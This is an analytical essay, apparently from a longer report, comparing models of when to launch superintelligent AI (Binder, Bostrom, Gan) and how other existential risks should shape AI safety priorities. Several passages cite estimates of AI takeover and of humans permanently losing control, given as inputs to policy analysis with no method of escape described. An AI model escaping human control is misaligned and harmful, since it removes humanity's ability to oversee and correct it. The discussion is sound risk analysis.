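| 1 percent | 50 percent | 2 percent | 5 years | 94 percent |

For a given starting risk, the chance of success at the best date depends only on the ratio of the background hazard, *d*, to the rate of safety progress, *k*. A tenfold rise in *d* therefore does as much harm as a tenfold fall in *k*. In practice *k* matters more, because people know less about it. The forecasts of existential catastrophe in earlier sections all put *d* below 0.1 percent a year, but nobody has measured *k*. The best date is 72 years away if *k* is 2 percent a year and 9 years away if it is 50 percent.

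The starting risk affects how long to wait before launching AI, but not how safe AI should be at launch. Someone who puts today's risk at 50 percent instead of 20 percent should wait about nine years longer and still launch when the risk falls to 1 percent.

In Binder's model, if safety research achieves nothing, so that *k* is zero, the best launch date is today, even if the launch has a 99 percent chance of killing everyone. This is because a constant background hazard makes some catastrophe certain eventually, and a 1 percent chance of permanent safety is better than none. The conclusion is hard to accept because, with a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, humanity would last another thousand years on average without superintelligence. Binder gives those years no weight, since the model treats everything before the launch as negligible compared with the value of success.

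The implication also no longer holds if people can reduce the background hazard by other means. If the total background risk over all future years were only 10 percent, and surviving without superintelligence counted as success, never launching would be better than launching a system with a risk above 10 percent.

### What a year of delay costs

Binder's example uses a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, a round figure slightly higher than the forecasts support. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, a ten-year halt to all technology lowers the probability of survival by about 0.065 percentage points per year. Assuming a loss of 0.1 points for each year of delay therefore errs towards launching early.

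Even so, a year of delay can be worthwhile without reducing AI risk by much. Waiting is better than building if *k* is larger than d(1 − r)/r. If AI risk is 20 percent, research has to remove only 0.4 percent of it in a year, which would take it from 20 to 19.92 percent. If AI risk is 10 percent, research has to remove 0.9 percent of it. Once AI risk is down to 1 percent, research has to remove about a tenth of the remaining risk every year, and further delay becomes hard to justify.

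Stephen McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion without the calculus. McAleese argues that delay tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others combined, and tends to raise it otherwise. That is a reasonable first guess, but Binder's formula shows why it can fail. Suppose AI risk is 10 percent and all other risks add up to 8 percent over a century. AI is the larger danger, but if safety research removes only half a percent of that risk each year, a year's delay lowers total risk by 0.05 percentage points through safer AI and adds about 0.07 from other causes. The effect of delay depends on how fast AI risk falls compared with how fast the other risks build up, so comparing the totals can give the wrong answer.

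### A government that fears for its own survival

Binder warns that decision-makers may not use humanity's hazard rate. A government cares about its own survival, and a state can fall in a war that most of humanity lives through. If leaders think their country has a 1 percent chance of destruction each year, then by the same formula, with *k* at 10 percent, they should launch when AI risk falls to 9 percent. They would wait about eight years instead of thirty. If humanity's background hazard is still 0.1 percent, launching that early lowers its chance of success from 96 to 90 percent. In a severe crisis, with a perceived hazard of 5 percent a year, the threshold is 33 percent, so a government facing a 20 percent AI risk would launch at once.

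Binder therefore worries that safety research could make AI safe enough for a reckless actor to launch. Suppose AI risk is 12 percent and a frightened government is waiting for it to fall to 9. If someone then publishes a technique that cuts the risk to 8 percent, the government will launch.

Whether the technique does harm depends on what the government would have done without it. If the government's fears were permanent, it would have launched about three years later with a 9 percent risk, so the technique helped a little. If the crisis would have passed within two years, the government might then have waited until the risk was 1 percent, in which case the technique did a great deal of damage. The worry is therefore strongest during a temporary emergency.

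### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

Binder's model counts only humanity's long-run success. Bostrom instead counts the years of life that people now alive can expect. He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. If aligned superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if

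(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40,

where *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone. The inequality holds for any *x* below about 97 percent.

That threshold depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If medicine did not cure ageing and people gained only 20 years, the acceptable risk would fall to 33 percent, or to 67 percent if life also became twice as good. The 97 percent figure compares launching only with never building superintelligence, so it does not justify launching at that level of risk if waiting would make the launch safer.

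To find the best date, Bostrom gives everyone a constant yearly chance of death before launch, m₀, of 1/40 or 2.5 percent, and a much smaller one afterwards, m₁, of 1/1,400. Expected years of life are then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − r(t))/m₁.

The first term is life before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best moment comes when

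r = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k).

If m₁ were zero, this would be Binder's formula with the ordinary death rate in place of the background hazard. The two models therefore differ mainly in this rate, which is 2.5 percent here and 0.1 percent in Binder's.

The table gives some of Bostrom's best waiting times, with a last row that uses Binder's hazard for comparison.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | 5 percent risk today | 20 percent | 50 percent | 80 percent |
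|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10 percent | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50 percent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90 percent | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 10 percent, but with Binder's 0.1 percent hazard | 16 years | 29 years | 38 years | 42 years |

Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because the work is soon done. Very slow progress also favours one, because people die during the wait while safety barely improves. Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and the rate of progress is between these extremes.

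Bostrom then adds further assumptions, some of which lengthen the best wait and some of which shorten it. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 8 months. It grows to 2.6 years if people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, because the distant centuries then lose most of their value. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best wait falls to zero. If people also value each extra year less the more years they already have, it rises to 1.1 years. This last assumption is realistic, since few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double the time they have left. Yet even in that version, launching at the best time carries an 18 percent chance of killing everyone, or 21 percent if the starting risk is 50 percent.

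### Why ordinary death decides the answer

Bostrom's argument is mainly a case for curing ageing quickly. Its 2.5 percent death rate represents heart disease, cancer, old age and other everyday causes. Adding 0.1 percent a year for war and pandemics only shortens the best wait in the 20 percent case from about eight months to about four. Keeping the 0.1 percent but removing ordinary death makes the best wait 29 years.

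The 2.5 percent also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of the world's population. A constant 2.5 percent gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it places many of the deaths too early, because most people alive today are fairly young and will probably live for decades. The decision about timing depends on the deaths that happen during the wait. With 0.8 percent in the formula, the best wait in the 20 percent case rises from eight months to about eleven years. The true best wait would be somewhat shorter, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it would still be many years.

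Better medicine would also make it less urgent to build superintelligence. Bostrom notes that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait fifty years for a much safer launch, because most people alive now would live to see it. He treats this as a variation on his main case and doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is without superintelligence. That likelihood matters a lot, because research on ageing is another way to save the same lives, without the risk of extinction.

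### The pause before deployment

Bostrom's more detailed model separates the years before developers can deploy AGI from any deliberate pause after that. He expects the start of the pause to be unusually productive, because researchers could study the real system instead of its weaker predecessors and use it to help with the work. In one scenario, AI risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for the next five years, and 2 percent a year after that.

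Suppose AGI is available now and launching it carries a 20 percent risk. After 3.6 months of this work the risk is about 14 percent, and after 1.3 years it is about 10.5 percent. Another five years would lower it only to about 8 percent. The best pause is 1.3 years, which is when the fast progress ends. If the starting risk is 5 percent, the best pause is 3.6 months, and if it is 80 percent, the best pause is 6.3 years.

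These numbers also favor hurrying at first. If AGI would normally take ten years and safety research is slow until then, Bostrom's best plan in the 20 percent case is to reach AGI immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. He calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth." The strategy depends on the burst of safety progress at the start of the pause, for which he has no measurements. The burst could be small if a dangerous system behaves well during testing, or if the developers who rushed to build it have no plan for what to test.

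Bostrom also considers whether the world might become more dangerous as AGI approaches. For instance, specialised AI could let more people make bioweapons or raise the stakes between rival powers enough to start a major war. He thinks a sudden change in death rates at that time would more likely be a rise than a fall, since new medicines need years of trials. If the death rate doubles to 5 percent a year, the best pause drops from 1.3 years to about 7 months with a starting risk of 20 percent, and from 6.3 years to 2.6 with a starting risk of 80 percent. With a starting risk of 50 percent, it does not change.

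Doubling the death rate adds about 200 million deaths a year, the number expected from a 2.5 percent yearly chance of a war that kills everyone. That chance is at least 25 times the existential hazard that the forecasts imply. Even a danger that large shortens the pause in the 20 percent case by less than a year.

In another version, nobody knows how risky the system is, but tests give some information. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system with a 95 percent risk almost always fails, but tests can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. The best plan is to launch early after repeated passes and keep working after failures. In one scenario this lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to 5.1 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 23 to 21 percent. In another it shortens the pause by two years and slightly raises the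 risk. Basing the timing on test results seems more sensible than choosing a date in advance, but it helps only if the people in charge are willing to delay the launch when the system fails a test.

### Objections and Bostrom's replies

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the calculation leaves out much of what people want. It counts the length and quality of their lives, but not their wish for humanity to continue. He suspects that most people, if offered a thousand years of life in exchange for even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030, would think the question was crazy. He also thinks nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent.

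Bostrom answered similar criticism from other readers when he posted the paper online. The researcher Jan Kulveit had complained that the surgery analogy gives the patient no say. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that analysing the trade-offs can still inform it. He added that the actual decision processes will probably not be morally ideal or fully legitimate, so the practical question is how people might nudge them. That describes the world fairly, but it does not answer Häggström's point that a developer should seek consent.

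Bostrom said he would not defend counting only existing people as the correct view all things considered, but he thinks it could be one part of a better view and is worth working out separately. Häggström calls the limitation to existing people a "deniability clause," because it lets Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion as merely the result of an assumption. Bostrom accepts that people may quote the paper loosely, though he repeats in its conclusion that the analysis considers only existing people and states that it supports no particular policy.

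Another reader objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom responded that voters and governments act more as if they cared about current citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. The reader replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction at all. The reader's argument is stronger, because one can discount future generations heavily and still think it matters whether there are any.

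A small concern for the future is enough to change the result. In Bostrom's basic model, with a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, life expectancy is about 1,121 years if the launch comes at the date that maximizes it, and about 1,023 if the launch comes after ten years. The longer wait reduces life expectancy by about 9 percent but cuts the chance of extinction from 19 to 7 percent. Anyone who would accept that loss to make humanity more likely to survive should wait the ten years.

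The formula also treats a 20 percent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of one person in five. Bostrom notes that his risk figure can stand for the expected share of people killed. Few people would accept the deaths of 1.6 billion people so that the rest could live for centuries. For anyone who cares about the future, a 20 percent chance that everyone dies is worse, because there might be nobody left to rebuild.

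Bostrom's strongest point is that delay also harms people, whom Binder's model leaves out. In Bostrom's calculation, old, sick and poor people gain most from an early launch because they have less to lose and less time to wait, while healthy young people do better by waiting. He argues that a policy which gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore favour earlier dates. He thinks concern for relatives does little to settle the conflict between these groups, because grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake while the grandchildren want to hurry for their grandparents' sake.

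### When AI is dangerous during the pause

Both models assume that AI does no harm until the launch. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, drops this assumption in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The paper studies the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that surpasses top experts at nearly every mental task. During this period, AI creates transition risk whenever developers move to a stronger model, and state risk as long as they operate the current one, so a pause stops the transition risk but not the state risk.

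Let *A* be the total AI hazard still to come, *m* the share of it that a month of safety research removes, and *w* the monthly hazard of running the current model. A short pause is then worth about

m·A − w

per month. This is close to Binder's condition, but the danger of waiting comes from AI itself. Early in the period the current model is fairly safe and nearly all the danger lies ahead, so a pause is valuable. Near the end, the current model is already very dangerous and there is little left to protect. In Gan's scenario, a pause with normal safety research does more harm than good if it starts after about month 16 of an 18-month development period.

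The scenario's main numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, development lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that humans permanently lose control. Gan's safer plan lowers that chance to 8 percent. The developer first spends 12 months using all its computing power for safety research, then follows the original development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to more safety research. Customers get nothing until the work is finished after 30 months, so they lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

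Neither percentage was estimated from data. The 75 percent is the AI Futures Project's judgement. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent, though for a broader question. The 8 percent also depends on the assumptions that safety research is productive enough, that knowledge about weak models still applies to strong ones, and that the danger ends once development is complete. If half the early knowledge became useless as models improved, safety research would have to be much more productive for the plan to give the same protection.

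Gan mainly asks what a regulator can promise without knowing how productive safety research is. Suppose the regulator promises to keep the combined hazard from three companies below about 5 percent a month and to delay development by no more than a year. In the scenario, the final model's hazard would be 57 times that limit without any safety work, so research has to halve it almost six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17 of the 30 months available. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no plan can keep both promises. The plan that leaves an 8 percent risk can keep them only if research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed.

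Bostrom prefers a pause at the end, when researchers have the real system, but in Gan's main scenario the best time is the beginning, before the models become dangerous to operate. A later pause is better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings also lose much of their value. When Gan assumes that productivity triples and early findings lose half their value, the best time for a year-long pause moves to month 9, but this lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 27 percent, from 30 percent for a pause at the start.

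Part of the disagreement is about what a pause involves. Bostrom imagines researchers studying a finished system in a controlled setting before anyone deploys it widely. In Gan's model, the hazard from the current AI system continues through the pause. If developers could shut down their newest system except for carefully isolated tests, *w* would be smaller and a late pause would be safer. But they would have to stop using their best system for research and for paying customers.

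AI's own state risk can easily exceed the background hazard. Even at the start of Gan's scenario, it is 0.24 percent a month, or almost 3 percent a year, which is about 28 times Binder's figure for everything else. Waiting is still better in that scenario because safety research, at its normal share of computing power, removes about 64 percent of the remaining hazard in a year. If AI were that dangerous to operate and research removed only a tenth of the risk each year, the launch threshold under Binder's formula would be above 20 percent.

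### Who sets the date

All these models treat the launch as a single event, but advanced AI may arrive as a series of releases over several years. Safety improves through work rather than time alone, so a pause in which nobody funds safety research would achieve little. The models also assume that success ends the danger, but misuse and conflict could continue even if AI does what its owners want.

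The most serious omission is competition. Binder's and Bostrom's models each have one decision-maker, though Bostrom says that nobody has full control over the date. Gan includes a rival only as a fixed limit on how long the leader can delay. But several companies and at least two governments are trying to build advanced AI, and the date depends on whichever moves first.

Competition changes the calculation even for a careful developer. If it believes a rival has a 20 percent chance each year of launching first, and considers that as bad as extinction, it should add 20 percentage points to its hazard rate. With *k* at 10 percent, Binder's formula then gives a launch threshold of about 67 percent. If it thinks a rival's victory would destroy only a tenth of the value of its own success, the added hazard is 2 points and the threshold is about 17 percent. Both thresholds are far above the 1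 percent that would be best for humanity. The rival can reason the same way, and each developer's haste then confirms the other's fear of being beaten to launch.

Disagreement about the size of the risk makes early launches more likely, even without hostility between developers. Suppose several developers all want to wait until AI risk is 1 percent, but one underestimates the risk by a factor of four. That developer launches when the true risk is 4 percent, about 14 years too early in Binder's main example. The more developers there are, the more likely at least one is to be this optimistic, and the others can't prevent its launch by waiting.

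A leading developer could pause on its own for as long as its lead lasts. Bostrom finds this kind of pause fairly attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, while the best pause in his 20 percent case is more than a year. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

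A longer pause would therefore need government action or an agreement between rivals, and both could go wrong. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways, including an exemption for military projects, secret work by countries that have signed, a temporary ban that becomes permanent, and a dangerous jump in AI capability when the pause ends. He sees more promise in a limited deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle. Such a deal might gain only a few months. But it would directly reduce each side's fear that the other will launch first, which is the part of the hazard that pushes most towards an earlier launch.

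## How the other dangers should change priorities for AI safety

Few people have any say in when advanced AI arrives, but many more have money to give or a career to plan, and governments have budgets to divide. Other dangers affect these choices because a war or pandemic could wipe out the benefits of AI safety work before anyone gets them, and because money spent on reducing one danger can't be spent on reducing another.

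### Discounting safety work for the background hazard

A safety project that will produce results in ten years helps only if civilisation survives until then. With a background hazard of 1 percent a year, the chance of survival is e^(−0.1), so the project loses about 9.5 percent of its expected value. At 0.1 percent a year, roughly the most that the forecasts of existential catastrophe support, it loses 1 percent. Survivable disasters would add a loss of about 5 percent if they had a hazard of 1 percent a year and each made half the work useless.

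The same discount applies to any project that takes equally long to produce results. A nuclear war that ended civilisation would also ruin a ten-year programme against pandemics, so the risk of one is no reason to prefer that programme to equally long work on AI safety. The discount affects priorities only when projects take different lengths of time. If the risk of such a catastrophe is 1 percent a year, a project that produces results in ten years loses about 8 percent of its expected value compared with one that produces them in two.

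People who rank problems usually compare their scale (how much good a solution would do), neglect (how little others are doing) and tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring). Problems often differ on these measures by far more than 10 percent, so a discount of that size can only reorder projects that were nearly equal. Ord's estimate of existential risk from AI is three times his estimate for engineered pandemics and a hundred times his estimate for nuclear war. If every doubling of a field's resources brings the same progress, an extra dollar does ten times as much in a field that has a tenth of the money.

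The arrival of AI is a much bigger threat to slow projects than war or disease. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. A book that needs five years to have an effect therefore keeps about 80 percent of its expected value. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to take effect, it will still be their best option about half the time, because the best option is often several times better than the next. If AI has an even chance of arriving within fourteen years, and the chance is the same each year, a ten-year project has a 39 percent chance of finishing after AI arrives.

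### How early AI changes the value of other work

The sooner advanced AI arrives, the less time other catastrophes also have to happen first. Will Aldred, a researcher on existential risk, illustrates this with a 0.5 percent yearly chance of nuclear conflict. The chance of a conflict before advanced AI is then 22 percent (1 − 0.995⁵⁰) if AI is 50 years away, and 7 percent if it is 15 years away. The table extends the example to a programme that halves the yearly risk.

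| | AI in 50 years | AI in 15 years | AI in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear conflict before AI | 22 percent | 7 percent | 2.5 percent |
| Reduction if the programme works at once | 10.4 points | 3.6 points | 1.2 points |
| Reduction if it takes five years to work | 9.3 points | 2.4 points | None |

Aldred concludes that shorter timelines make everything except AI less important. This follows from two doubtful assumptions, that nothing the programme achieves matters after AI arrives and that the yearly risk stays the same until then.

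AI progress may raise the other risks, for the reasons given in earlier sections. If it tripled the chance of nuclear conflict from 0.5 to 1.5 percent a year, the total risk over 15 years would be 20 percent, almost as high as the risk over 50 years at the original rate. Some protective measures would also become more valuable. For example, controls on the materials for biological weapons do only modest good when lack of knowledge already stops most attackers, but they matter more if AI supplies that knowledge.

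The transition may also be slow, because governments may still need time to negotiate and verify disarmament after an AI can do all skilled work. If that took another ten years, the dangerous period in Aldred's second case would last 25 years, and the chance of conflict would be 12 percent.

Work on other problems may also help the transition to advanced AI go well. Governments that have practised managing crises together would be better at handling an AI emergency. Some effects of this work could last well beyond the transition, just as campaigns for democracy and against slavery that began before the Industrial Revolution shaped the societies that came out of it.

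Expecting AI soon is therefore a better reason to change the work within each field than to abandon the field. Someone who expects AI in ten years should favour crisis communication between nuclear powers over arms reductions that would take decades. In pandemic work, early warning and quick production of protective equipment become higher priorities relative to refitting buildings with better ventilation. Climate risk builds up slowly, so expecting AI soon weakens the case for work on climate change as an existential risk more than it weakens the case for work on war or disease.

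### Whether to prepare for early or late AI

People working on AI safety also have to decide which arrival date to prepare for. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) gave a reason, which he called nearsightedness, to put off much of the direct research. The further away a danger is, the more likely researchers are to work on the wrong part of it, or to do work that others would have done anyway. He thought research done then might have less than a tenth of the value of research done later.

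Ord wanted people to start by choosing a good direction, building skills and recruiting. An hour of recruiting could bring in a hundred hours of later work. He made an exception for research that must go through many stages in order, since extra staff at the end cannot make up for a late start. Surveys at the time put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away, so there seemed to be time for this preparation.

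*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that uncertainty about when AI will arrive justifies more direct work early on. If AI comes soon, few people will have worked on making it safe, so each extra year of work is more likely to matter. Only people working now can prepare for early AI, while many others will have a chance to work on late AI. Researchers can also see more clearly what early AI will need. The paper adds that a catastrophe, the background hazard, might prevent later work.

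His first model compares the value of an extra unit of work on AI that arrives within 20 years (*S*) with its value for AI that arrives 20 to 70 years away (*L*):

value ratio = (p_S/p_L) × (n_S/n_L) × (R_L/R_S).

Here *p* is the probability of each case, *n* is how relevant today's work would be, and *R* is the total work people will have done by the time they need it. Cotton-Barratt asked a few colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. By their median estimates, early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, work on it was 1.5 times as relevant, and late AI would receive ten times as much work. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so work on early AI was about three times as valuable as work on late AI.

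His second model assumes that work on a problem attracts more work on it in the same proportion. The value of extra work then depends on how much people have already done, which the median estimate put at three times as much for late AI. The value of work on early AI relative to late AI is therefore 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work on late AI about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models and thought they weakly favoured more attention to early AI.

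His "soon" period ended in 2035, and many forecasters now think AI is at least as likely to arrive before then as in the following fifty years. If the two periods are equally likely and the other estimates stay the same, the ratios rise to 15 and 3. The other estimates have surely changed too, because far more people now work on the safety of current systems, but the case for preparing for early AI still looks stronger than it did in 2015.

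The argument also applies to nuclear war, which could happen this year, so urgency alone does not favour work on AI. But governments and scholars have worked on the risk of nuclear war for eighty years, and under Cotton-Barratt's assumption of diminishing returns, another year of that work adds less than another year of work on AI safety.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions whether people can do more good if AI comes early. The note compares cases in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It grants that the early scenarios are more neglected and that AI is more likely to escape human control in them. But if AI comes later, people working on safety have time to gather money, staff and knowledge. Their resources have grown by 10 to 25 percent a year.

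Forethought concludes that work to prevent an AI takeover has the most effect if AI is two to ten years away. Experienced researchers who can start at once should concentrate on the early part of that range, and funders on the later part, because new organisations need time before they can use large sums well. Work on other problems, such as preventing a small group from using AI to seize power, has the most effect if AI is more than ten years away.

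Avoiding a takeover is worth more if the rest of the future is likely to go well. William MacAskill and Mia Taylor of Forethought each estimated the value of that future, and their estimates were 29 to 54 percent higher for 2035 than for 2027. The forum version, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, breaks the estimates into parts, including the chance of avoiding wars, pandemics and other catastrophes over roughly the next century.

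| AI research automated by | Taylor: chance of avoiding other catastrophes | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 97 percent | 98.5 percent |
| 2035 | 96 percent | 97 percent |
| 2045 | 95 percent | 95.5 percent |

Waiting from 2027 to 2035 loses only 1 to 1.5 points here, and MacAskill says this hardly affects the overall result. Power grabs and the values of whoever controls AI matter much more in both sets of estimates. Taylor calls several of the numbers "illegible guesses," so they are weak evidence about the best date to prepare for. But the other catastrophes would decide the matter only if they were many times more likely than either MacAskill or Taylor thinks.

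### How risk reductions multiply

Surviving one danger is of little use to people who die from another. If AI carries an existential risk *a* and the other dangers carry an independent risk *b*, the chance of surviving both is

(1 − a)(1 − b).

Removing the AI risk does less good when the other risk is higher. It raises the chance of survival by a(1 − b), where a is the AI risk and b is the other risk. When both risks are 10 percent, the chance of survival rises from 81 to 90 percent, a gain of 9 points. If the AI risk stays at 10 percent but the other risk is 50 percent, it rises from 45 to 50 percent, a gain of 5 points.

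By the same formula, work on nuclear war is worth less to someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone. When two projects reduce their risks by the same number of percentage points, the one working on the larger risk adds more to the chance of survival. For example, cutting AI risk from 10 percent to 9.9 percent adds about 1.11 times as much as eliminating a nuclear risk of 0.1 percent. If AI risk starts at 50 percent, a cut of the same size adds about twice as much as eliminating the nuclear risk.

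*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) tested whether people understand this. In the first experiment, 783 Americans divided an imaginary $100 million among projects against three independent disasters. The instructions gave the chance of each disaster and how much the money would reduce it. Participants rightly gave more to projects where money achieved more, but they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to preventing the disasters humanity was least likely to survive.

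The tasks often involved enormous risks. In one of the study's examples, humanity has a 4 percent chance of surviving one disaster and a 40 percent chance of surviving another. Raising the first chance to 9 percent is better than raising the second to 80 percent, because the chance of surviving both is then 3.6 percent (0.09 × 0.4) rather than 3.2 percent (0.04 × 0.8). Elga agreed in an online discussion that the effect is modest when every risk is below 10 percent. For risks that small, adding up the percentage points of risk that each project removes is accurate enough.

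In the study's model, every dollar spent on a given risk achieves as much as the last, so dividing money between risks can achieve less than spending it all on one. Suppose $100 million would cut AI risk from 10 to 5 percent, or the risk of nuclear extinction from 1 to 0.5 percent. Spending it all on AI raises the chance of survival from 89.1 to about 94 percent, while an even split raises it only to about 92. In practice, the first few million dollars spent on a risk usually buy the best projects, which is a good reason to fund several fields, unlike the wish to give every danger its share.

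### What it is worth to survive this century

The risks of later centuries matter too, because they determine how much future there is to save. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad reaches a surprising result from the simple model described earlier, in which every century has the same value *v* and the same extinction risk *r*. If humanity survives this century, it gets the value of this century plus that of the expected future, which comes to

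v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r.

An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *fr*. Its value is therefore

fr × v/r = fv.

The level of risk cancels out. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of civilisation, whether the risk is large or small.

| Risk per century | Value of surviving this century | Chance added by halving the risk | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
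| 20 percent | 5 centuries | 10 points | Half a century |
| 2 percent | 50 centuries | 1 point | Half a century |
| 0.2 percent | 500 centuries | 0.1 points | Half a century |

Reducing risk by a given number of percentage points is worth more when the total risk is low. Cutting this century's risk by one point adds a twentieth of a century to civilisation's expected future if the total risk is 20 percent per century, and half a century if it is 2 percent. Believing that civilisation will always be in great danger therefore weakens the case for protecting it.

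*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) applies this to a proposal to spend $250 billion on reducing biological risk by 1 percent. The original calculation assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years. Under one of its three estimates of the danger, each year of life saved would cost $31 to $1,600. Thorstad puts the cost at $12,500 to $625,000 if total existential risk is 20 percent a century, but finds that it barely changes from the original estimate if total risk is 1 percent.

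These results affect the choice between funding AI safety and funding malaria nets. They have much less effect on the choice between AI safety and nuclear security, because preventing extinction from either cause saves the same future. Someone persuaded by Thorstad might give less to both but still rank them in the same order.

The model fits AI badly if most of the danger comes in a single transition. Suppose the transition carries a 10 percent risk and each later century carries a constant risk. Removing the AI risk then adds ten centuries to humanity's expected future if the later risk is 1 percent per century, but one century if it is 10 percent. To people who care about the distant future, this tenfold difference matters far more than a discount of 9.5 percent over the next decade.

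Advanced AI could also change the later risks. One reader of *Summary* objected that Thorstad's paper leaves AI to a footnote, even though AI is the main reason people expect risk to fall after the time of perils. Another calculated that an AI that permanently halved a 20 percent risk per century would raise the value of the future from four centuries to nine, which is a large gain but far from an astronomical one. A third doubted that any danger could stay at 10 percent a century once a civilisation had defences against everything it knew of. If that reader is right, work that makes AI safe does more than work that only prevents a war, because it also helps make later centuries safer.

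### The case for governments to fund all of it

Governments don't need a view about the distant future to justify spending on these dangers. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, make the case with the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Ord's estimates of 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war, they calculate a combined risk over a century of

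1 − (0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17 percent.

Spread evenly, that is about 1.85 percent a decade. The average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley propose protective measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume these measures would lower the risk of catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the measures would save about 181,500 of 330 million American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80 percent of the benefit goes to Americans already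 alive.

The weak step is the reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley call plausible but do not derive. On their most cautious assumptions, the measures pay for themselves if they remove about 0.06 percentage points, a thirtieth of a 1.85 percent risk. But the superforecasters' estimates imply a much lower risk of 5 billion deaths, somewhere between 0.13 percent a decade for extinction and 1.2 percent for catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity. If the true figure is 0.2 percent, the measures would have to remove almost a third of the risk.

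The case for the pandemic measures is safer. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the proposed measures cost.

| Proposed American measures | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Biodefence, such as prototype vaccines and protective equipment | $176 billion |
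| Monitoring of waterways and wastewater for pathogens | $122 billion |
| Stronger enforcement of the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Nuclear measures | At most $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | At most $10 billion |

About 94 percent of the money would go to biological risks, although AI is the largest risk in the calculation. This is partly because a national network of sensors costs far more than diplomacy or research. The split also shows why a government shouldn't divide its budget in proportion to the risks. If a pandemic programme saves lives more cheaply than other public spending, a larger danger from AI is no reason to reject it.

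Jones (2025) estimates a much larger sum for AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk*. Given the value governments place on a life, a person should be willing to pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of death. If AI poses that risk within the next twenty years, it could justify spending 5 percent of national income each year, depending on how effectively the spending reduces the risk. In most of Jones's scenarios, spending at least 1 percent is justified even without counting future generations.

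For the United States, 1 percent of GDP is about $300 billion a year, while Shulman and Thornley propose spending at most $1 billion a year on AI. Their figure covers research and policy work they can already describe, whereas Jones asks what protection would be worth if more money could buy it. Nobody knows whether AI safety could use $300 billion a year, but the gap suggests that governments could spend many times more and the benefits would still justify the cost.

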